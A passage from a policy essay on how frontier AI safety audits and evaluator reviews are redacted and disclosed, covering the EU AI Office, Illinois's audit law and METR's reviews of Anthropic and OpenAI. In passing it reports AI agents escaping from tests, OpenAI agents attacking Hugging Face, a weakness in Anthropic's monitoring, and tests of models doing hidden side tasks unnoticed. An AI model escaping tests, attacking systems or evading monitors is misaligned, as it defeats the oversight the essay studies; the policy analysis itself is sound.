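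The AI Office used its new powers within the month, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the 24th seems more likely.

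Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one of them to developers about safety, security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic. A Model Report should already cover external evaluations in some detail, so the Office may have found too little detail in some reports, or may have written to companies that had not signed the code or had older models.

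The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. (Arab48 links the figure of 30 to safety measures, but Mondaq's more detailed account links it to copyright.) A request does not prove a breach, and some of these companies may have had only older models. Even so, this is a poor start for the one summary that the Act requires from every developer of a general-purpose model. If so many companies had not published a compulsory summary after a year, they may be no more reliable in publishing a safety summary that depends on their own view of what is necessary.

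The requests also show the advantages of giving the details to an authority. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and it is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A company with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Journalists and researchers with the full report could do none of this, although they could press the Commission to act. For now, they know what the Commission asked about but not what the companies replied, because the Commission's duty of confidentiality covers the answers too.

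An authority also needs enough skilled people to use what it receives. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the code praised the AI Office's staff but warned that there were too few of them, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They had written the code for about 5 to 15 developers, and feared that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. The Commission has some outside help. Virkkunen said it draws on recommendations from a scientific panel of 60 experts.

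### The company summarises its own assessment

Under the code, the company assesses its own model and chooses which parts of the assessment to publish. Brundage and colleagues object to companies "grading their own homework", and a Model Report fits that description fairly well. The hypothetical developer's true but reassuring summary of 34 tests completed and 88% of harmful requests stopped could be accepted as a high-level description of its risk assessment.

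Defenders of the EU scheme can reply that the AI Office has the unredacted report and can compare it with the summary. A company that expects a comparison has a reason to write the summary carefully. But the code does not require the Office to compare them, and if officials find a misleading sentence, their duty of confidentiality may limit how they can correct it publicly. They could press the company to rewrite the summary, but readers might never know why it changed.

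Outside evaluators can contradict the company more openly. The code requires signatories to give an adequate number of them free access to a model after release, unless the model is at least about as safe as an earlier one. If they follow the rules on responsible testing, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. It normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. An evaluator could therefore show that the filter misses one request in eight. The six unfinished tests would probably stay secret, because testing a model does not reveal which internal checks a company skipped.

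The auditor's attestation in Brundage and colleagues deals with this gap more directly. An auditor with access to internal records would know that the company had required 40 tests, and could refuse to call the summary fair unless it mentioned the six that were not completed. A standard format would also help, since a compulsory entry for "required tests not completed before release" is hard to fill in misleadingly. Neither safeguard would require the company to publish its methods or reveal how to get past the filter.

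Attestation also has weaknesses. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether "stopped 88%" is a fair way to report a 12% failure rate, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may accept the more flattering wording. The proposal also says only that a company could publish an attested summary. Unless a law or major customers require attestation, the companies with the worst reports have the most reason to publish an unattested summary.

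## The case for letting the developer redact for every reader

Under Illinois's audit law, state officials will get each yearly report only after the developer has redacted it. The third position is that the developer should remove dangerous or valuable details from every copy that leaves the company, including the regulator's, because it knows best which details those are. In the EU, by contrast, companies send the authorities the full document, or close to it, and redact only the public version.

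Governor JB Pritzker signed the audit law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026.

### Reasons for redacting the state's copy

Nobody seems to have made a full public case for letting the developer redact the report for every reader. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of the bill, but OpenAI's argument was about creating a national standard. Opponents mostly complained about the cost of audits and the lack of agreed standards for them. Representative Daniel Didech told Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers were comfortable keeping the requirement because enough specialist and accounting firms could do the work. The reasons for redacting the state's copy therefore have to come from the Act, the practical risks and law firms' advice to developers.

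Security is the most persuasive reason. An official who had never run an AI system might not realise how much a single sentence about a weakness, such as METR's sentence about Anthropic's monitors, would help an attacker, but the developer would. The developer also knows which weaknesses it has already fixed, so an honest developer could redact less than a cautious official might.

Fewer copies of the full report also mean fewer chances of theft. Both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Agency) would hold a copy, and a hacker would need to break into only one of those offices. The risk depends on how well they protect their files. Supporters would need evidence on this, because a general suspicion of government computers could justify withholding almost any information from almost any regulator.

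Members of the public can also request state records under Illinois's Freedom of Information Act, but lawmakers exempted unredacted audit reports from such requests, so the Act is not a good reason for redaction.

When everyone gets the same version of a report, the public can see everything the regulator learned from it and judge whether the regulator responded properly. If the EU's AI Office ignored a warning in a confidential Model Report, outsiders might never find out.

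Developers also have a reason to redact that they are less likely to give legislators, which is that audit reports can be used against them. The law firm Cooley warns that the reports "may inadvertently become roadmaps for regulators" by exposing unresolved risks and gaps between a company's policies and its conduct. It says the findings could also become evidence in lawsuits, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. This is sensible advice for a company, but it is a poor argument for redaction because audits are largely meant to help regulators find unresolved risks. Cooley does not suggest redacting reports for this reason, and the Act would not allow it.

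The industry group TechNet raised a better objection when its representative, Ninia Linero, told senators that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. A developer could reasonably fear that officials would treat one auditor's opinion as fact. But it could publish a reply, as companies do under the Digital Services Act, and the regulator could read both the audit report and the reply.

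### What the Act requires

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the company must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act.

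Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that its model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

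Under Section 10(d)(1), the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. But the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and require confidentiality. An auditor who accepts all these conditions may leave with very few working papers, and the report could then be the only detailed account of what they saw.

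In the report, the auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. They must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed. The auditor can do all this without reproducing test questions or transcripts. A careful auditor could leave most of the dangerous detail in the working papers, so every copy of the report would need fewer redactions.

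Section 10(d)(4)(A) gives the developer 30 days from receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions", and to send "a copy of the redacted report" to the Agency and the Attorney General. The next clause lets both offices request access to the report, but again "with redactions". The 30-day deadline is shorter than the three months companies have under the Digital Services Act, although Illinois sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

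Section 10(g) permits redactions that are necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit is not a permitted reason. The word "necessary" makes the test stricter on paper than the Digital Services Act's, under which a company only has to consider that publication *might* cause harm. However, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the redactions as a matter for the developer's discretion, which is fair in practice because nobody has to approve them.

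The developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Illinois readers will therefore be better informed than European ones about why passages are redacted. Under the Digital Services Act, a company sends its reasons to the authorities, who can also read the redacted passages. The Illinois Act makes the reasons public but guarantees only the auditor and the developer access to the passages.

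The developer must also keep an unredacted copy for as long as "a frontier model is deployed" plus five years. If "a frontier model" means any frontier model, a company that always has one on the market could never discard a report.

### Which copy the regulator gets

Law firms have given their clients different accounts of what the state receives. Cooley lists a redacted version for the public and "the audit report" for the Agency and the Attorney General, which seems to mean the full report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a copy that the developer provides on request and does not mention redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) say the state gets the redacted copy. DLA Piper is the most direct,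 noting that no provision expressly entitles any state body to an unredacted copy.

The statute supports the reading by Latham, Skadden and DLA Piper. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and transmit "the redacted report", which most naturally means the same document. Crowell's description seems to merge two separate duties. The developer must send the redacted report without waiting for a request, and must also grant access when either office asks.

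The duty to grant access is puzzling, though, if both offices already have the redacted report. One possible explanation is that they can demand a fuller version. Section 10(g) permits only *necessary* redactions, and the developer may not need to hide a passage from the Attorney General, whose copy is exempt from records requests, even if it must hide that passage from the public.

This is a reasonable argument, and a court might accept it, but it is probably not the best reading. The access clause refers to the redactions "permitted under subsection (g)", and that subsection does not distinguish between readers. The bill's history also counts against this argument.

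### How the state lost its access to the full report

On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, filed an early version of the audit rules, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). It would have let the Agency and the Attorney General see the auditor's report on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". Eight days later she filed a replacement, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which makes the state's access subject to the developer's own redactions.

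| Subject | Version of 11 May | Version of 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| What the auditor can see | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules that the developer may impose |
| What the public gets | A redacted report, with no deadline | A redacted report and a summary within 30 days |
| What the state can see on request | The report, with redactions only where federal law requires them | The report, with any redaction that Section 10(g) permits |
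| Exempt from records requests | Incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use | The same, plus unredacted audit reports, auditors' working papers and some employee reports |

The Senate's Executive Committee recommended the second version by 13 votes to none (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 315*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill on 21 May after adopting four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert, but the General Assembly did not change the rules on audits and access again. Lawmakers replaced a text that gave the state almost everything with one that gave the developer a say, so a court would hesitate to conclude that the two meant much the same.

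It is unclear who wanted the change. Schweikert reports that the amendments followed requests and recommendations from the Agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. The additions included protocols for protecting proprietary information. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, had complained on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. His complaint was a good reason to require qualified auditors, as the second version did, but it does not explain why the state should see less of their work.

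In *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), Edly-Allen explained that she gave up a more stringent bill because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in negotiations. That bill was a Senate version of Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also provided for audits. The redaction clause may have been another such compromise, but that is a guess. Edly-Allen also told Moore, "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within," but under the final Act, the developer redacts the outside reports before the state receives them.

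The second version also exempted unredacted reports from records requests, so a journalist could not have obtained a developer's trade secrets from the Agency that way, even if the state had kept its original access. The narrower access adds protection only against leaks, theft and the officials themselves.

### Other routes to the full report

Section 15(f) exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report that the Agency or the Attorney General possesses. The audit rules do not require a developer to provide an unredacted version, but the exemption would still matter if the state obtained one some other way.

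A developer might volunteer the report, perhaps to show officials that a controversial redaction was justified, or an employee might disclose parts of it. Section 20 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they give the Agency or the Attorney General information that they reasonably believe reveals a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them. The Act also exempts these employees' reports from records requests, but it refers to reports "made under Section 30", apparently a drafting error, since that section does not concern whistleblowers. If an employee attached an unredacted audit report, the separate exemption for that document would still apply.

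The Attorney General could also sue. Parties to a civil lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from each other, and the full audit report would be an obvious request. The developer should still have it because of the retention rule.

Short of a lawsuit, the Act gives officials little help in obtaining the audit report. It does not let them issue subpoenas or inspect companies. Every large developer must name a contact person to receive inquiries from the state, but the Act does not require the developer to answer them. The developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement with "all the information required by the Agency". The Agency could try to use this requirement to demand the audit report, but the argument would be weak because the contents that the Act lists are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

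Section 30 preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so if another Illinois statute lets the Attorney General demand documents from a company, the Attorney General keeps that power. It could matter more in practice than the access clause, because officials could use it before deciding whether to sue.

### Audits in earlier state laws

Other states considered compulsory audits for frontier AI before Illinois did. California's SB 1047 called for yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally included them too, but lawmakers removed them because of industry opposition, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025 without an audit requirement.

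| Law | Status | Independent audit | Audit report that the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly, in the bill | None, because it never became law |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not required | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In the original bill, but not in the law | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly | Redacted by the developer |

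Latham notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But a developer can meet this requirement by explaining its own policy, and neither law requires an auditor to check whether the developer followed it. Even a heavily redacted report from Illinois would therefore give officials information that California and New York have no equivalent way of getting.

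The Illinois wording could spread. OpenAI endorsed the bill, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company sees the three states' laws as the foundation for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Lawmakers elsewhere who copy the audit requirement may also copy the redaction clause. They could just as easily copy the 11 May version, which differed by only a few words on redaction.

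A federal law could also displace part of the Illinois scheme. Under Section 17, the Agency must designate federal rules that meet four conditions, and a developer that follows those rules counts as complying with Illinois law to the extent that it meets them. The conditions include independent audits with requirements at least "substantially equivalent" to those in Illinois, but none expressly mentions publishing the report or sending it to a state. Depending on how the Agency interprets equivalence, a developer that followed the federal rules might not have to send Illinois even a redacted copy.

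### What an attorney general can do with a redacted report

If the hypothetical developer's published framework required the safety tests, the auditor would have to describe the six unfinished ones if the omission was material. Section 10(g) offers no obvious ground for redacting that description. The Attorney General could read it on the developer's website and sue, because a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A redacted report may therefore be enough to start a case about this kind of management failure.

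The leaky filter is a harder case. The audit would cover it only if the developer relied on it to reduce a catastrophic risk, for example by blocking questions about biological weapons. The developer could then plausibly redact the category, the 12% miss rate and the kinds of request that got through, all on grounds of public safety. The Attorney General would learn only that a filter had a weakness of unknown size in an unknown subject, which is a poor basis for a penalty that has to depend on the violation's severity. The Agency is responsible for emergencies and homeland security, so it might want to know which weapon the filter had failed to cover, but it could not find out from the report.

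An unjustified redaction would be harder still to deal with. Failing to publish or transmit a "compliant document" is a violation, and an over-redacted report is arguably not compliant. But to prove that a redaction was unnecessary, the Attorney General would need to know what was under it. The published justifications help a little, because officials would have good reason to question a developer that cited cybersecurity to hide a passage about which managers approve a release. They would probably not notice a false justification that sounded plausible.

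Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, which expressly rules out private lawsuits. The Act requires officials to review every incident report that a developer submits, but it does not require them to review audit reports.

Defenders of the Illinois approach can reasonably reply that the redacted report only has to show officials where to start. An auditor who has seen the unredacted material must state whether the developer substantially complied. If the answer is no, or if the reason for a redaction looks weak, the Attorney General can sue and ask for the original. Until then, neither state office has to store the unredacted report, which would be a target for theft. The developer also risks a penalty if it publishes a materially misleading summary, since the Act prohibits misleading statements about compliance with its framework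 unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

That reply works well when the visible text contains a warning, but badly when the auditor, whom the developer chose and paid, was too lenient and reported that the developer complied. The best evidence of leniency, such as a test that was too easy or a sample that was too small, would be in the description of the methods, and the developer might redact some of that as a trade secret. The Attorney General would then have little reason to sue and no easy way to find one.

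The Act already contains the basis for a better compromise. A developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises without copying them. It could offer the same terms to a few state officials, who would read the full report there, so the state would have no copy to leak, lose or release.

Illinois already requires large developers to send the Agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Officials must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Developers write the summaries, so they can leave out the most dangerous details. But if the Agency can be trusted to store the summaries, its staff can probably be trusted to read an audit report in the developer's office.

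## The case for letting the auditor decide what is published

Under the first three positions, the company prepares the public version of the report, and most readers have to take its word that nothing important is missing. Supporters of the fourth position want the auditor to write the public version instead. If the company still writes it, the auditor could at least tell readers what kind of material the company withheld and whether it mattered.

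The main argument for letting the auditor decide is that on the day of publication, only the company, the auditor and perhaps a regulator know what the redactions hide. The company has an interest in hiding bad findings, and the regulator may have a duty of confidentiality, which leaves the auditor to tell readers whether the redactions matter. If the auditor writes that they do not affect the conclusions, readers learn something they could not have learned from the redacted text, and the company loses no secrets. An auditor's attestation that a company's summary is fair also helps, but the company still chooses what to emphasize.

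The closest examples are reviews that evaluators have published by agreement with AI developers, rather than any law.

### How much the public could learn

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer. At every level, the evaluators first give the developer their full findings in private.

At the lowest level, the public learns nothing, not even that a review took place. This best protects secrets and reputations, so more developers might agree to take part. A developer may still fix what the evaluators find, but it faces no public pressure to do so.

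The evaluators could instead announce the review, naming the developer, the purpose and the dates but none of the findings. Technology companies already do something similar when they advertise their security certificates but show the audit only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement, and a nuclear power plant can disclose that it had a peer review whose results are confidential. People may take the announcement as a sign that the developer did well, even though it would read the same if the evaluators had found serious failures.

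A summary report would cover the scope, the main findings, the recommendations, and the access the evaluators had. It takes less work to prepare and to check for secrets than a longer report, but readers cannot examine the evidence. The evaluators and the developer may also disagree about what belongs in it. The developer might want to leave out a near miss because it harmed nobody, even though it revealed an important weakness.

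A detailed report adds the methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions, and can summarise the terms on which the evaluators worked. Readers can separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, and other developers can learn how the evaluators found a weakness. However, a detailed report also contains more text to argue over, may take longer to publish, and gives attackers and competitors more information to use. Some developers may refuse to take part.

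Either kind of report could come with an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication later. The clause might persuade a nervous developer to agree to a review. But if the developer used it, the public would learn only the review's purpose and dates, and would not know whether the developer had blocked the findings or the review was always meant to be private. Developers would also have most reason to use the clause after a bad review, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

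Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months and a guarantee that developers cannot block them. Developers would have a limited time to point out factual errors and a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Developers would publish a reply saying which recommendations they would adopt and when.

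This is considerably more than Homewood, Williams and colleagues suggested a year earlier in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). They discussed almost the same four options for reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework, but they assumed that the company would decide what to disclose. To reduce bias, the reviewer could write the summary and either write or at least sign off a detailed report.

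Homewood and colleagues combined the options into three packages:

| Package | What the public gets | What large customers, industry bodies and governments get |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | A statement that the review took place, with the result if the company wishes | Nothing further |
| More ambitious | The overall result | A summary report |
| Comprehensive | A summary report | A more complete version, under confidentiality agreements |

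Even the comprehensive package gives the public only a summary, but it is properly tiered, with a fuller version for customers and governments. The 2026 proposal focuses on one detailed report for everyone. Sophie Williams co-wrote both papers. The 2026 paper came after AI agents had escaped from tests at several companies, which may explain why it proposes more disclosure.

### When the company writes and the reviewer comments

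Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them, including passages withheld from the public. The first was a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a catastrophe. METR received drafts with and without the redactions, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance (METR, 2025).

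METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 4.6, is more specific. METR considered four things:

- the nature and extent of the redactions,
- whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave for them in public,
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and
- whether any hidden passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

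Anthropic made five redactions and marked each with a footnote. It attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found no intellectual property in one of them, though the passage was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would also have cited operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Overall, it judged that publishing all five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

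These corrections are small, but they show that someone outside the company checked each label against the text beneath it. Illinois's law requires developers to publish their reasons for redactions but does not require such a check.

METR's check covered only what Anthropic had cut from the report, but a company can also leave things out of the first draft. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public version, though it published some of them itself. For example, it revealed that Anthropic had acknowledged methodological problems in an experiment on how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. METR also dropped an objection because of private information that it did not describe, so readers have to trust its judgement.

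A reviewer that publishes its own review can also contradict the company publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of a report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". A company would be unlikely to include that sentence in its own summary. METR had also seen Anthropic's planned changes, and promised a further review if the final public text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could obtain a favourable review of one version and publish another.

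Anthropic's commitment to outside review is fairly loose. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, took effect in February 2026 and provides for a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says only that it will work towards a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external reviews of these reports, so it could publish one without a review and say it was still working towards the practice.

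Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an external review of the company's August 2026 report, but had not done so when the blogger thezvi wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Reviews of two sections followed on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's list of publications. Readers therefore had to wait about two months to learn whether an outsider agreed with Anthropic.

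### When the reviewer writes and the company redacts

In its other publications, METR is the author and the developer asks for removals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies shared confidential information and, as Charnock and colleagues report, let METR publish without the companies' approval. METR states near the top that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of them was important to its conclusions. This statement replaces a mark at every omission, which keeps the report readable but prevents readers from seeing how much was removed for each company.

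OpenAI had a much broader right to redact the report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, than companies have under the Digital Services Act or the Illinois law. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the July 2026 incident at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in August. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues still consider the report a useful precedent because it describes the evidence, the limits on access and the significance of the redactions.

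OpenAI influenced more than the redactions. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

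Readers should probably worry more about how an evaluator's wish to be invited back affects a report than about redactions. Evaluators can tell readers that a paragraph is missing and why, but it is much harder for them to explain how the report would have read if they had been less concerned about future invitations.

Control over the text also cannot make up for missing evidence. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they could have missed something important even with full control over what they published.

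Evaluators can say a lot about redactions without revealing the contents. After METR published an earlier report on an OpenAI model, METR employee Lucas Sato listed some of the missing material in an online comment, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for the company to review a public report not intended as "a robust formal oversight artifact", which suggests he might expect stricter terms for a formal audit.

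| Publication | Who saw unredacted material | Who could remove text | What the reviewer said about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | METR | Anthropic, from its own report | Justified on balance |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | METR | Anthropic, from its own report | A verdict on the five redactions, with corrections to two labels |
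| METR on four developers, 2026 | METR | METR controlled publication but left out some confidential context | A general statement that nothing else important was missing |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | METR and Redwood, without direct access to infrastructure data | OpenAI, almost anything not already public | An account of the redactions' significance |

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

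In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a permanent team of outside evaluators with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise about access, and his company said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

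As late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure could make evaluators hard to find, because few organisations are qualified to do this work.

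Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Its first embedded evaluator is to be Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, the first report from an embedded evaluator could need Anthropic's approval.

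OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators say whether it made major redactions.

In a public letter in September, the evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Existing contracts can fall far short of these conditions. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

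Most people involved accept that a developer may protect real secrets, so their public positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Passages that contain a secret and are also evidence of a risk are harder to settle. Amodei's category of "commercially sensitive" information is broad enough to cover a breach of the company's own safety rules, because customers might leave if they heard about it. His rule against removing unfavourable findings should keep such a breach in the published report, but only if someone other than the developer also has a say in whether the rule applies.

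### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that vary a good deal between agreements.

Apollo Research has the most detailed publication terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, and publish two reports on their methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can assess for themselves.

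Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule prevents an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives the company a say over findings that rest only on what employees remember. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical developer told an evaluator about the six unfinished safety tests. The evaluator could not publish that information until it found the test records or the company confirmed the breach.

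The other agreements offer the public less certainty. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some lessons as it goes. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower project than it had proposed.

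Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they give evaluators much less access than employees have. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

### Evaluators need to be invited back

The strongest reason to doubt this position is that an evaluator who annoys a developer may lose access. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's account of editing the Hugging Face report suggests that such pressures can affect careful evaluators too, although they said they feared that developers would stop inviting evaluators in general.

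METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in March and its evidence in May 2026, and by the autumn it was reviewing Anthropic's next risk report. Supporters can cite this as evidence that a developer can tolerate public criticism. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both reviews and in the pilot before them, so these cases do not show how a developer would treat an evaluator who told the public that the developer's main conclusion was wrong.

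Independent funding helps only up to a point. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it still cannot enter a developer's offices without permission. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job with the developer, and having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings. These are sensible precautions against evaluators becoming too friendly with the developer, but they do not stop the developer from ending a voluntary arrangement.

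Employees may also be afraid to help evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from them, whoever is right about the dismissals, and the right to publish will be less useful.

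### Evaluators may misjudge what is dangerous

A developer can also reasonably worry that outsiders will publish something harmful by mistake. METR said that a flaw it found in Anthropic's monitoring would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. Someone who has spent three weeks with those systems may not know which other details would help an attacker. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

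The usual reply to the worry that an evaluator might publish dangerous details is that the developer would read the report first. Its engineers could flag those details, and the evaluator would have good reason to listen because it would not want to be responsible for an attack. The evaluators could also leave their notes on the developer's premises. Nor are they necessarily careless about security. METR thought only one label in the Opus 4.6 report understated a security concern, and that label was Anthropic's.

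The developer and the evaluator may still disagree, for example about whether to name the category of harmful requests that the hypothetical filter misses. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend a period for repairs and then check the result. During that period, the evaluator could withhold the category but tell readers whether the omission was material.

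## Do the published versions keep what readers need?

The Digital Services Act offers the best test of a public tier, because companies have published audit reports under it for three years in a row. None of these reports covers ChatGPT, which has yet to have its first audit. But the auditors had a similar task, since they had to examine recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The companies decided what to redact from the published versions.

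A public report can lack information because the company removed it or because the auditor never did the work needed to provide it. Releasing the full report would help only in the first case.

### Three rounds of reports

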